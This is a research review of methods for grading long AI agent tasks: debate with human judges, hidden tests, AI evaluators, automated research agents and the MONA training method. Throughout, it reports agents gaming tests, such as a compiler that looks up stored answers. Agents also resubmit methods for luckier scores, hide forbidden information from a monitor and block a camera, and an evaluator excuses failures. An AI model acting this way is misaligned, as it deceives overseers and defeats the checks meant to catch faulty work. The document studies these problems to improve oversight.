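The best-known test with human judges is Khan, Hughes and colleagues' *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). The judges answered questions about science-fiction stories they were not allowed to read. Each question had two possible answers, and two copies of GPT-4-Turbo, which could read the story, each argued for a different answer over three rounds. The debaters could quote the story, and a program marked each quotation as genuine or unverified.

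In a second condition, called consultancy, a single model argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. The table shows how often human judges and language model judges answered correctly.

| What the judge saw | Human judges | Language-model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and the two answers | 60% | 48% |
| One model arguing for one answer | 78% | 54% |
| A debate | 88% | 76% |

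In earlier research, people who could read the stories answered 89% of questions about them correctly, and Khan and colleagues expect the figure to be higher for the questions they chose. Letting judges question the debaters did not improve the judges' accuracy.

The 21 judges spent more than 1,000 hours making 6,476 judgements, or at least nine minutes per judgement. At $150 an hour, each judgement would cost about $23, although people without special expertise would probably charge less. The stories are about 7,000 tokens long and take roughly 20 minutes to read, so debate saved only about half the judge's time. Unlike the judges in the theorems, these judges read the whole debate, which was up to 900 words long. The saving might be much greater for work that takes days to read, but the experiment didn't test that.

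An accuracy of 88% would be too low for finding false passes, because they are rare. If 2% of accepted attempts are false passes and a judge is right 88% of the time on both good and bad work, only 13% of the attempts the judge rejects will be false passes. Khan and colleagues raised accuracy to as much as 98% by combining six judgements and giving more weight to confident ones. At that accuracy, half of the rejected attempts would be false passes, and each label would cost about $140.

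Combining judgements would probably help less with open-ended work. Khan and colleagues chose questions that everyone who read the story without a time limit answered the same way. Reviewers of a patch may share a mistaken standard, as in the earlier example of a maintainer panel.

In the experiment's most encouraging result, language-model judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, because the added persuasiveness helped the side with the correct answer more. Khan and colleagues had each debater write up to 32 versions of an argument and used the one that a language model rated most persuasive. In consultancy, more persuasive arguments made the judges less accurate, much as training made Wen and colleagues' models better at misleading people. Selecting among arguments is a weaker test of debate than training debaters on the judge's verdicts. Khan and colleagues also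 caution that their models had already been trained in ways that favour honesty, and that deceptive models might behave differently.

Other results are mixed. In two 2022 studies, Parrish and colleagues found that one or two turns of debate between people did not help judges answer hard reading questions. Michael and colleagues (2023) had no success using language models as debaters on the same kind of stories. A 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues used weaker language models, rather than people, as judges. Li and colleagues say these more recent studies provide some evidence that debate helps language-model judges.

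### Debates about long tasks

Recent theory on debate goes beyond what experiments have tested. In October 2026, Li and colleagues still cited studies from 2023 and 2024 as the tests of debate between real language models. They also mention a similar but distinct method, a 2025 system for training models to write mathematical proofs in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism. Neither their paper nor *Debate is efficient with your time* reports an experiment with human judges, or gives a time or price for a judgement. The theory papers use a software change and a social-science project as examples of long agentic tasks, but do not test debate on them. The human-judge studies by Khan and colleagues and by Michael and colleagues both used questions about short stories.

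For agents that act in the world, Irving and colleagues proposed holding one debate per action. If a person took nine minutes to judge each debate, a task with 1,000 actions would need 150 hours of judging, which would cost $22,500. They suggested training a model to predict the person's verdicts in most of these debates, but Wen and colleagues found that an agent can learn to exploit a model trained to imitate human judgement.

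A single debate about the finished work would take less of the judge's time but demand more of the debaters. They could quote from the record of what the agent did, and a program could confirm each quotation, as in the story experiment. But Bob would have to find the decisive line in a record of a week's work. Khan and colleagues found that in 67% of the debates that human judges got wrong, the side with the correct answer had chosen its quotations poorly, even though the story was only 7,000 tokens long.

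## AI evaluators that inspect long software projects

Developers can also use an evaluator to look for faults in a long project. An evaluator is an AI agent that opens and runs the finished work, writes its own tests and searches the record of what the agent that did the work tried. This suits tasks where an agent builds a whole program from a written description or works through dozens of steps, because nobody has time to read everything it produces. But to find out how often an evaluator is right, developers need a more trustworthy judgement of the same work.

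### Tests that the agent cannot see

One way to judge a long software project is to run tests that the agent never sees. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gives coding agents 30 tasks, each to build a complete program. The smallest is a parser for a common data format, with a reference solution of about 1,500 lines, and the largest is an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines. The agent gets a description, some skeleton code and an average of 59 visible tests that each check one feature. An average of 93 more tests stay hidden and check those features in combination.

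In the database task, for example, the visible tests check separately that the program can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups. A hidden test combines all three in one query. The description requires such combinations and the reference solution passes both sets of tests, so a correct program should pass both. Zhao and colleagues measure the gap between the shares of visible and hidden tests that a program passes.

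Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, whatever the model. One database program passed all of them but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its code for each feature worked alone and did not share information about the tables. In a more blatant case, an agent asked to write a compiler instead wrote a program that looked up stored correct outputs for the visible test programs. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier version from the same run was a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The software selected versions by visible score alone, so it kept the lookup program. Training that rewarded the visible score would also favor the lookup program over the real compiler.

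Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, although deliberate exploits were rare and most of the gap came from features that did not work together. Weaker models had larger gaps, perhaps only because the combinations were too difficult for them. Stronger models still had gaps, and Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, had gaps of 43 to 48 points under all three search methods tested.

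### Larger programs have larger gaps

The worst gap was 21 points among tasks with reference solutions under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those above 25,000 lines. Zhao and colleagues fitted a line to the 90th percentile of the gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, and found that it rises by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size. The fit is loose (R² = 0.21), so size alone predicts the gap on any one project poorly.

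Sparser testing of the long tasks probably explains part of the increase. The short tasks have about 10 visible tests per 1,000 lines of the reference solution, and the long ones have about 1.2. At the short tasks' rate, an average long task would have about 470 tests instead of 54.

More visible tests don't always help. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combine features, the gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap on the compiler task rose by 25 points, and the gaps on several other tasks barely changed. The database task has only 11 hidden tests, so its 26-point drop amounts to about three tests.

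Hidden tests can also have gaps. Zhao and colleagues tested a 186,000-line compiler that Claude had written under human supervision. It had passed a well-known suite of more than 900 test programs but passed only 83.3% of SpecBench's hidden tests for compilers. Most of the failures involved faulty programs that a compiler should reject, such as one that gives a function too many arguments. The well-known suite contains only valid programs, so the compiler's developers had never tested whether it rejected faulty ones.

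Hidden tests are a stronger label and are fairly cheap. If an engineer needs ten minutes to write each one, 93 tests take 15.5 hours and cost about $2,300 at $150 an hour, or roughly $7 per attempt over 320 training attempts. But the tests stay independent of the training grader only as long as developers keep them out of the reward.

### An evaluator that writes its own tests

Writing hidden tests for every project still takes people's time, so the Qwen team built an evaluator that works from the project description alone. *The Verification Horizon* explains that the evaluator turns the description into a checklist of required functions, tests the program against each item, and reports the share of items passed and an overall score.

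The team tried it on 104 tasks from NL2Repo, a benchmark in which agents build a whole software repository from a written description. They collected up to four versions of each project from several models and ran the original project's tests on them. The evaluator had no access to those tests. The team then measured how often the version the evaluator scored highest also did best on the tests. With four versions, random choice would be right about 25% of the time.

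In the first trials, the evaluator often read the code without running it, and it sometimes repaired the program before judging it or excused failed tests. The team rewrote the evaluator's instructions to prevent this. The table shows the results with Qwen-Plus as the evaluator.

| Version | Main change to the instructions | Chose the best project | Average shortfall in tests passed | Correlation with the original tests |
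|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run tests as well as reading the code | 57.9% | 8.6 points | 0.49 |
| 2 | Test the whole program from end to end | 63.9% | 8.8 points | 0.53 |
| 3 | Do not repair the code or excuse failures | 62.4% | 8.1 points | 0.56 |
| 4 | Read only the parts of the code that matter | 67.4% | 8.9 points | 0.60 |
| 5 | Follow a long list of further rules | 59.6% | 9.8 points | 0.54 |

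The team concludes that moderately detailed instructions help but too many rules overwhelm the model. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks in the table. With 104 tasks, each percentage in the third column has a standard error of nearly 5 points, and a newer Qwen model's accuracy varied by about 10 points between repeated runs. From the first version to the fourth, the evaluator chose the best project more often, but the shortfall, which is how far the chosen project fell behind the best one on the original tests, did not improve because the evaluator's wrong choices fell further behind.

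The scores are also a poor basis for accepting work. The instructions define 8 out of 10 as a passing score, but projects that scored at least 8 under the fourth version passed an average of only 62.5% of the original tests. Claude Opus 4.7 was the best of four models the team tried as evaluators, with a correlation of 0.71, but the 30 projects it gave the top score still failed 28% of the tests. Some of those failures may be due to overly strict tests, like those OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified.

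Even so, selecting training data by score helped a little. The team trained a small model to imitate 9,139 projects that the evaluator had scored at 8 or more, and it reached 23.5 on a test of building repositories. Training on the same number of randomly chosen projects gave 21.6. Training on all 19,050 projects, with no evaluator, gave 24.8, so using about twice as much data helped slightly more than filtering by score.

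### Cheap, faithful and hard to exploit

*The Verification Horizon* compares graders on three qualities. *Scalability* is whether developers can afford to use the grader on every training attempt, *faithfulness* is how much of the user's intention it captures, and *robustness* is whether its verdicts stay reliable when the work is unusual or when an agent trains against them. The Qwen team argues that most graders have only two of these. Tests are scalable and fairly robust but cover little of the intention, language-model judges are scalable and faithful but easy to exploit, and expert review is faithful and robust but too expensive to use on every attempt.

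The team overrates experts, since the people in Wen and colleagues' study approved more wrong work after the model was trained. The team's point about language-model judges has better support. When the team trained a model to build web pages, judges that only read the code and looked at screenshots gave higher scores to longer code, and the model learned to write longer code. An evaluator that clicked through the pages in a browser did not have this effect, and the model it trained did better on new tasks. Running the work therefore seems to make an evaluator harder to exploit, at least through longer code.

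To make its coding tests more robust, the team added a monitor that reads the record of each training attempt and looks for tricks such as searching the web for the original fix. When the monitor finds one, the training algorithm reduces the reward. Between rounds of training, an AI reviewer reads a sample of recent attempts and adds new tricks to the monitor's list.

The team compared training with and without the monitor on three versions of SWE-bench, whose tasks are much shorter than building a repository.

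| Average share of attempts | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests and triggered the monitor | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed the tests without triggering the monitor | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed the tests in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The total pass rate fell by nearly 8 points, as expected if some of the earlier passes came from cheating. However, the counts came from the monitor itself, so an attempt that used a trick not on the list would appear in the second row as honest work. The figures show that training removed the behaviour the monitor detects. A human audit of a few hundred attempts from the second row would show how much of the work counted there was sound.

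### Checking claims against the record

A finished project does not show everything the agent did. An agent may say that it checked an account or ran a test when it did not, and an evaluator that accepts the claim will reward a false report. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluator called Sauron that treats the agent's statements as claims to be proved.

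Sauron uses a rubric to evaluate an agent's work. One part searches the agent's files and the record of its actions and proposes findings. A second part checks each finding against the passage it cites, and the system accepts a verdict only if checked findings support it. In one example, the agent had to update a savings report. The saved report listed $1,147 in Amazon spending, but the account data in the record listed $1,832.48, so Sauron marked the criterion as unmet.

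Sanayei and colleagues tested Sauron on 100 personal-assistant tasks with 2,586 criteria. Two people had marked every criterion and agreed on 95%, and a senior annotator settled the rest. Using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Sauron found 97% of the unmet criteria, and 94% of the criteria it marked as unmet were in fact unmet. Its F1 score, the usual way to combine these two figures, was 0.96.

| Evaluator | What it can inspect | F1 | Cost per task |
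|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron | Final files and the record | 0.96 | $2.98 |
| Gandalf | Final files | 0.92 | $3.88 |
| Archipelago | Changes to the files | 0.92 | $20.58 |
| Autorubric | Only the agent's final message | 0.65 | $0.76 |

Sauron's verdicts differed from the annotators' on only 65 criteria, and all but three of those differences were over how to read the criterion, not over the evidence. But a task has 26 criteria on average, so if errors are independent, Sauron would get every verdict right on only about half of the tasks.

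The researchers also planted faults in other records, including false claims and simulated reward hacking, to make 637 pairs of faulty and clean versions. Sauron detected 97% of the faults and wrongly flagged 2% of the clean versions, at 21 cents per check. At those rates, it would flag 194 of the 200 false passes in the earlier example of 10,000 accepted attempts, along with 196 good attempts. Screening all 10,000 and auditing the flagged attempts at $150 each would cost about $60,600, or $312 per false pass found, compared with $7,500 by random audit.

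That estimate is optimistic because each planted fault came with a criterion written to detect it. Sauron did worse on TRAIL, a set of 148 records in which people marked 841 real errors of 21 types. It located 73% of the marked errors in records of general research tasks but only 43% in records of software repair. Sauron also has not been tested against an agent trained to deceive it. Sanayei and colleagues warn that text written to sway the evaluator could still mislead the model that checks the findings.

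### When the evaluator is the same model

A company that trains the strongest model available has no stronger model to evaluate it. If the company uses the same model as the evaluator, the model may miss its own mistakes. For example, if an agent misreads a contract because of something it learned in training, a second copy may misread it in the same way.

In *VeriHarness*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) had a model make ten attempts at each task and then used the same model to check them. One copy looked for points where the attempts disagreed and consulted the source files to decide which were right. Another looked for errors in the points where all ten agreed. A third read both sets of findings, chose the best attempt and corrected it.

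Errors were strongly correlated across attempts. On APEX-Agents, the ten attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 agreed on 917 of the 1,692 points that Zhang and colleagues examined. All ten were wrong on 34% of those 917, or about 18% of all the points. If the attempts had erred independently, even a 50% error rate would have made all ten wrong on only about one point in 1,000. Some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the rubrics, which would also affect all ten attempts, but such mistakes are unlikely to explain why a third of the agreed answers were wrong.

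Checking helped mainly where the attempts gave different answers. On those tasks, the attempt that the system chose scored 6.1 points above the average of the ten, compared with 0.6 points where all ten gave the same answer. In about 70% of the cases where the checker missed a shared error, it had confirmed a correct intermediate result, but the mistake came in a later step.

The objection is partly right, but the same model can still catch some of its own errors. Across five benchmarks, choosing an attempt and correcting it raised the average score by 6.2 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 6.4 for Opus. Checking a figure against the source file can expose a mistake no matter which model checks it.

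Self-criticism without new evidence is less reliable. In an earlier study that Zhao and colleagues include with SpecBench, agents tried to speed up GPU code and were asked after each improvement whether they were exploiting the benchmark. Asking this reduced the share of runs that improved the visible score without improving real performance from 78.5% to 59.1% on one set of tasks, but raised it from 44.1% to 64.8% on another.

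Zhang and colleagues also let the checker in VeriHarness read its failures on practice tasks, together with the grader's verdicts, and write itself a list of things to check. When the list started empty, this raised the checker's score on new APEX-Agents tasks by 11 points. On each of two benchmarks, the model independently learned not to treat a calculation as confirmed just because it matched the other attempts. These lessons depended on outside verdicts, so a developer who wants an evaluator to catch the kinds of errors it tends to miss still needs stronger labels on some of the work.

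### What the evaluators were compared with

Each evaluator's reported accuracy depends on the judgement used to check it. Only Sauron's main test used people's verdicts on the work itself.

| Evaluator | Source of the trusted judgement | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's evaluator | The original project's tests | Faults that the tests don't cover |
| Sauron | Human verdicts on 2,586 criteria | Faults that the rubric doesn't mention |
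| VeriHarness | Mostly AI judges, some with expert rubrics | Faults that the judge also misses |

The problem is most serious for VeriHarness. On one of its five benchmarks, Claude Opus 4.8 did the work, checked it and served as the judge, so an error it overlooked in all three roles would count as a success. SpreadsheetBench 2 is a better test because a program recalculates each spreadsheet and compares it with a reference. VeriHarness gained 4.2 points there with Opus and 4.9 with Gemini, so at least part of its improvement is real.

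Zhang and colleagues produced about 26,000 attempts for slightly more than $100,000, or about $4 each. Ten attempts at a task therefore cost around $40 before any checking. Even if the checking cost only about $3, as it did for Sauron's tasks, evaluating one piece of work this way would cost about $43, roughly 14 times as much as with Sauron. But training already produces many attempts at each task, so a company would not have to pay for them again.

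### How cost grows with the length of the record

The tasks Sauron evaluated were short compared with a week's work. Half involved 20 or fewer tool calls, and half the records had 53 or fewer entries. Sauron saves money by retrieving only the passages of each record that it needs. When Sanayei and colleagues gave it the whole record at every step instead, the cost tripled and accuracy barely changed.

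The difference would grow quickly with longer records. If an evaluator rereads the whole record at each step, and longer records require more steps, the cost grows with the square of the record's length. The table shows three simple possibilities, starting from Sauron's cost of about $3 for a record of 53 entries.

| Entries in the record | Same number of searches | Searches grow with length | Whole record reread at every step |
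|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | $3 | $3 | $9 |
| 530 | $3 | $30 | $900 |
| 5,300 | $3 | $300 | $90,000 |

Storing text that the model has already read would lower the figures in the last column, but not change how they grow. The figures in the first column stay low because the evaluator examines a smaller share of the record. Examining that share may be enough to check whether the agent consulted one account, but not to establish that it made no mistakes. On TRAIL, where Sauron had to look for any of 21 types of error, it cost $5.68 per record, two to three times as much as the simpler evaluators in the comparison.

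Sauron also bases its search limit on the number of criteria, not the length of the record, and marks a criterion as unmet if it runs out of searches before reaching a verdict. On a much longer task, the same limit would produce more false fails. Raising it would avoid some of them but cost more.

No one yet knows how accurate these evaluators are on work that would take a person weeks. Program size and the number of entries are only rough substitutes for task length, and few long tasks have a measured human time. In January 2026, METR's collection included 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but only five had measured human times. Paying one person $150 an hour to complete an eight-hour task costs $1,200, so money is probably a smaller obstacle than finding qualified people who can spare a day or more.

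Trusted verdicts on the agents' work would cost more. If an expert needed two days to audit a week-long project, auditing 100 projects would cost $240,000. If 20 of them turned out to be false passes and the evaluator had caught 16, its measured detection rate would be 80%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%.

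## AI-run research whose conclusions nobody can readily check

A week of research is harder to evaluate than a week-long software project, which at least ends with a program that an evaluator can run. The conclusion of the research can be wrong even if all the code behind it works. Suppose an agent reports that a new training method makes language models more honest. Other teams may discover a year later that it doesn't, or nobody may ever test the method again, but a company that trains agents to do research needs to judge the claim much sooner.

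### Researchers who had just answered the same question

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, asked people who already knew the problem for that judgement. They took one research question from each of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The researchers who wrote those papers, and had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

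One question was whether developers can control a language model's personality traits through separate adjustments to its weights. The other was how to build a detector that raises an alarm when a model for tabular data loses accuracy because the new data differ from the old. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, rented computing power and web access.

The agents did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing crashed machines, but the authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personality paper scored 2 and the detector paper 1. In the personality study, the agent chose five traits by hand, trained the model on text typical of each trait, and measured the trait mainly by counting typical words, so the measure was partly circular. In the detector study, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found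 that they failed, and concluded that no such signal could help. The reviewer called this a "proof by example" fallacy. Testing the code would not have caught either error.

These labels also have weaknesses. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. One wrote in a side comment that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper". Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. They have published the reviews for others to check, and they plan to test newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.

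Blind peer review avoids some of these biases but is very noisy. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A second committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the first accepted.

Kirgis and colleagues report that they studied only two papers because in-depth grading takes experts days. If a review takes two eight-hour days, it costs $2,400 at $150 an hour. Reviewing 320 training attempts at one question would cost $768,000 and take 640 working days. Finding more questions may be even harder than paying for the reviews, because each question requires an unpublished paper and willing authors. Once that paper is public, agents can look up the answer, and one of the two papers in the study already is.

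### Research with a number to improve

Labels are much cheaper when progress can be measured numerically. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents look for ways to train bad behaviour out of language models. The work came partly from Anthropic, and the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents worked on ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy and obeying disguised harmful requests.

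Each behaviour had three to five public benchmarks, and a method's result on each was the share of the possible improvement it achieved. If training raised a model's truthfulness from 40% to 70%, the method closed half of the gap to 100%. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any of them is zero. A method that closed half the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would therefore score 0, although its ordinary average would be 33%. The software also rejected any method that clearly reduced the model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

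Five agents worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours, and each agent cost about $4 an hour in model use. That is at most $960 for roughly 150 scored methods, or about $6 per method, plus half an hour of training on one processor.

A method could raise these scores without improving the behaviour more generally, so Chen and colleagues checked the results in other ways. They kept one benchmark hidden from the agents, and the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on it for all ten behaviours. Methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. The selected methods did better than no training in almost every comparison using conversations run by Petri, an auditing tool that puts a model in simulated scenarios designed to provoke bad behaviour. Using several benchmarks seems to have mattered, because improvements from optimising only one did not carry over.

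The agents also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven behaviours for which the researchers made proposals. This comparison favours the agents, because the researchers had up to eight hours for an idea and could not revise it after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 noisy scores.

Some agents tried to exploit that noise. A monitoring system found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. The true number could be higher, since Claude Opus 4.8 also made the final decision on each suspected case.

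Even when benchmark scores improved without cheating, the intended outcome sometimes did not. When Chen and colleagues required more original methods, the winning method for reducing sycophancy scored at least as well as the usual one on the benchmarks but did worse in the Petri conversations.

The measure would also not detect damage to abilities such as programming, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements last through extensive further training. The measure covers only failures that somebody has already identified and built a benchmark for. An agent could make far fewer attempts at fixing failures that appear only during days of agentic work. In 48 hours, it could fit in 96 half-hour training runs but only one two-day test.

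In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. That version's score for good behaviour reached 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. The experiment used Petri both to guide the search and to measure the result, so the 65% is weaker evidence than the tests on hidden benchmarks.

### Could honest AI researchers produce false confidence?

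Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute worry about the parts of alignment research (work on making AI systems do what their developers intend) that have no such measure. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a company that uses AI agents to study whether its next model is *scheming*, or covertly pursuing a goal of its own. They argue that the agents could produce a convincing but wrong safety assessment even if none of them is trying to deceive anyone.

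The argument starts from tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people systematically misjudge. An example is deciding how much a model's honesty in artificial tests reveals about its behaviour in real use. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a supposed medium for light, without good evidence. This example shows that a whole field can share a mistake for decades, but not how often that happens in alignment research. The disagreement between NeurIPS committees isn't evidence of shared mistakes, since those would make reviewers agree.

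Bowkis and colleagues argue that training agents for human approval leaves mostly errors that reviewers miss. The table gives an invented example in which a reviewer catches 90% of obvious errors and 20% of subtle ones.

| | Before training | Training removes obvious errors | Training also adds subtle errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors | 80 | 10 | 10 |
| Subtle errors | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Errors the reviewer catches | 76 | 13 | 17 |
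| Errors the reviewer misses | 24 | 17 | 33 |

In the middle column, the reviewer catches a much smaller share of the errors, but fewer errors get through than before. A higher concentration of errors that reviewers miss therefore doesn't make the research less reliable unless the agent also learns to make more of them. Wen and colleagues found that their models' wrong answers became more convincing after training, which suggests that an agent can learn to do this.

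Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a file `scheming_test.py`, revealing to the model under study that it is being tested. Once somebody has noticed this kind of mistake, a simple program can check for it, so it is mainly a concern for developers the first time it occurs.

The most original part of the argument is about how people combine many studies. Suppose a company starts with a 50% probability that its next model is scheming. It then runs ten studies, each of which has a 50% chance of detecting scheming and never gives a false positive. If the studies are independent, all ten would miss a scheming model only once in 1,024 cases, so ten clean results would reduce the probability of scheming to about 0.1%.

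Suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten studies rely on the same false assumption and would miss any scheming model. The chance that all ten miss it is then about 0.1 + 0.9/1,024, or 10.1%. After ten clean results, the probability of scheming is 0.101 / (1 + 0.101), or about 9%, which is about 90 times the first estimate. A hundred more clean studies that rely on the same assumption would leave it at about 9%. A single clean study that does not rely on the assumption, and is as sensitive as the others were meant to be, would cut it to about 5%.

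The calculation doesn't show how common such shared assumptions are. But AI researchers that are copies of one model are likely to have more of them than human researchers from different backgrounds. In the VeriHarness experiment, repeated attempts by one model often contained the same errors.

In most sciences, later work exposes errors like these. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research can't rely on this, because a mistaken assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous model before anyone notices the error. Their argument applies mainly to future systems, since they accept that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch. Companies can therefore still learn from mistakes, although the lessons may not carry over to much more capable models.

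### The case for AI-assisted review

The best reply is that people and AI systems can often judge research they could not have produced, so AI reviewers might become useful before AI researchers are reliable. Kirgis and colleagues' experiment gives this reply some support. Each agent could consult an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper. The reviewer never recommended acceptance and raised many of the same objections as the experts. For example, it described the personality traits as "hand-picked", which was also the human reviewer's complaint. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning their studies.

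The AI reviewer was worse at judging which faults mattered. It listed the fatal ones among many minor ones and usually gave a "weak reject" to work that the experts rejected outright. A separate AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts. Kirgis and colleagues also point out that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record. A cheap first test of whether the AI reviewer can recognise good work would be to give it the human authors' own papers as well, without saying which was which.

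Bowkis and colleagues propose similar tests with known answers. Developers could use research completed after a model's training data ended, or have non-specialists use AI help to judge work and compare their verdicts with a specialist's. They could also have one team hide errors in a set of papers and another team look for them with AI help. Like other built episodes, these would cover only errors that somebody thought of.

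These tests could show that AI-assisted review works on problems whose answers people know, but they can't directly show that it works where experts share a mistake. Bowkis and colleagues say debate between AI systems has the same gap, because existing methods don't properly combine uncertain claims that depend on one another. Geoffrey Irving, one of the paper's co-authors, also co-wrote the original proposal for AI debate.

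Any reviewer also needs the records behind a result. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that carry out research automatically. Developers had released code for 83% of the systems, but random seeds or activity records, which are needed to reproduce a run, for only 38%. Publishing these would cost little compared with an expert's time.

### Physical experiments as labels

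Some research questions have answers that a laboratory can measure. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes a project with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, in which GPT-5 proposed experiments and robots carried them out. The project aimed to lower the cost of making a protein using the contents of broken-up bacteria instead of living cells.

Smith, Wong and colleagues explain in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* how the laboratory graded each proposal. GPT-5 chose the ingredients and their amounts. Robots mixed four copies of each recipe in tiny wells and normally left them for about 20 hours. The protein glows, so a machine could measure how much each well had produced. GPT-5 used the results to design the next round.

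In six months, the laboratory tested 36,000 recipes and produced almost 150,000 measurements. The best recipe made the protein for $422 a gram, compared with $698 for the best published result. The improvement wasn't all due to GPT-5. Halfway through, staff improved the bacterial extract and the DNA, and they gave GPT-5 internet access and the paper describing the earlier record.

Each label was cheap. At the earlier record's price of $1,676 per litre, the ingredients for one 20-microlitre reaction cost about 3 cents. Ingredients for four copies of each of 36,000 recipes would cost about $4,800, before plates, equipment and staff. Speed was a bigger constraint. A reaction took about a day, but the project completed only six rounds in six months. At that pace, 100 rounds would take more than eight years.

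These labels were also noisy. At first, the standard deviation across copies of the same recipe was more than 40% of the average. Staff changed the ingredient solutions and reduced this to a typical 17%. With four copies, the average still has a standard error of about 8.5%, so one test can't reliably separate two recipes whose true yields differ by 10%.

Results in the small wells imperfectly predicted the final result, which Smith and colleagues measured in larger tubes. Of the six best recipes, the one with the lowest cost in tubes produced the least protein in the wells. A recipe that did well for one protein also didn't always work for others. When Smith and colleagues tried one of the six recipes on 12 other proteins, only half of those proteins reached a level visible in a standard test.

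Other physical experiments give measurements that an expert still has to interpret. Ding and colleagues cite A-Lab, an automated laboratory whose developers reported synthesising dozens of compounds. Other researchers later questioned how the laboratory had identified what it made.

The protein project also allowed a rare comparison between AI review and physical results. In the first three rounds, a language model acting as a senior scientist scored GPT-5's designs before the robots ran them. The best recipes came from both high-scoring and low-scoring designs, and costs also fell in two later rounds without scoring. Smith and colleagues do not consider this conclusive, but the results do not support the idea that the AI reviewer could pick out the best experiments in advance.

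### Rewarding each step for its foreseeable merit

Developers could judge each step as the agent takes it rather than wait for a final result. Stuhlmüller and Byun argued in 2022 for supervising an AI system's process instead of its outcomes. In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues turned a related idea into a training method and tested it at Google DeepMind.

Suppose a research agent chooses an easy benchmark on Monday, and this makes its method look good on Friday. Ordinary reinforcement learning passes Friday's reward back to Monday's choice. It trains the agent to maximise

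*r*₁ + *γr*₂ + *γ*²*r*₃ + …,

where *r*₁ is the reward for the current step, *r*₂ and *r*₃ are later rewards, and *γ* is a number up to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. MONA trains each step only on

*r*₁ + *a*₁,

where *a*₁ is an overseer's judgement, made on Monday, of how useful the step is likely to be. If the overseer sees no merit in the easy benchmark, the agent gains nothing from choosing it. The overseer doesn't have to discover the trick, only to refrain from approving steps without a good reason.

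Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods on three small tasks. In the loan task, they made nationality a perfect predictor of the correct decision but told the agent not to use it.

| Task | What ordinary training taught the agent | Result with MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | To write correct but very easy tests | Lower training reward, but better programs on hidden tests |
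| Summarise a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide | To hide the nationality in the tone of the summary | About the best decisions possible without nationality |
| Push one box into a hole while a camera watches | To block the camera and push in two boxes | One box in the hole |

The loan result is especially relevant to research. A monitor checked the summaries for mentions of nationality and found almost none, yet the ordinary agent described an English applicant more negatively than an otherwise identical Welsh one. MONA prevented this with the same monitor and rewards.

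The protection disappeared when Farquhar and colleagues based approval on results, by having a fixed copy of a model finish each loan application and using its success as the approval score. The agent again learned to hide the nationality in the summary. A research supervisor who waits to see whether an experiment succeeds before approving its design would create the same incentive. Farquhar and colleagues therefore prefer foresight to Liang and colleagues' hindsight ratings. But an agent trained with MONA can still gain by persuading the overseer that a bad step is promising, the problem that hindsight ratings reduce.

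The evidence for MONA comes from simple settings. Both language-model tasks had only two steps and used Gemini 1.5 Flash, now an old model. MONA also can't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing a program that simply stores the expected answers. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend it for current systems and would improve monitoring first.

MONA's main drawback is that agents don't learn good strategies if overseers don't recognise them as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. Experts first took it for a blunder, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. In the protein project, a rule that allowed only highly rated designs would likewise have excluded some of the best recipes. MONA also doesn't correct the shared mistakes that worry Bowkis and colleagues, because an overseer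 with a false assumption will approve steps that rely on it.

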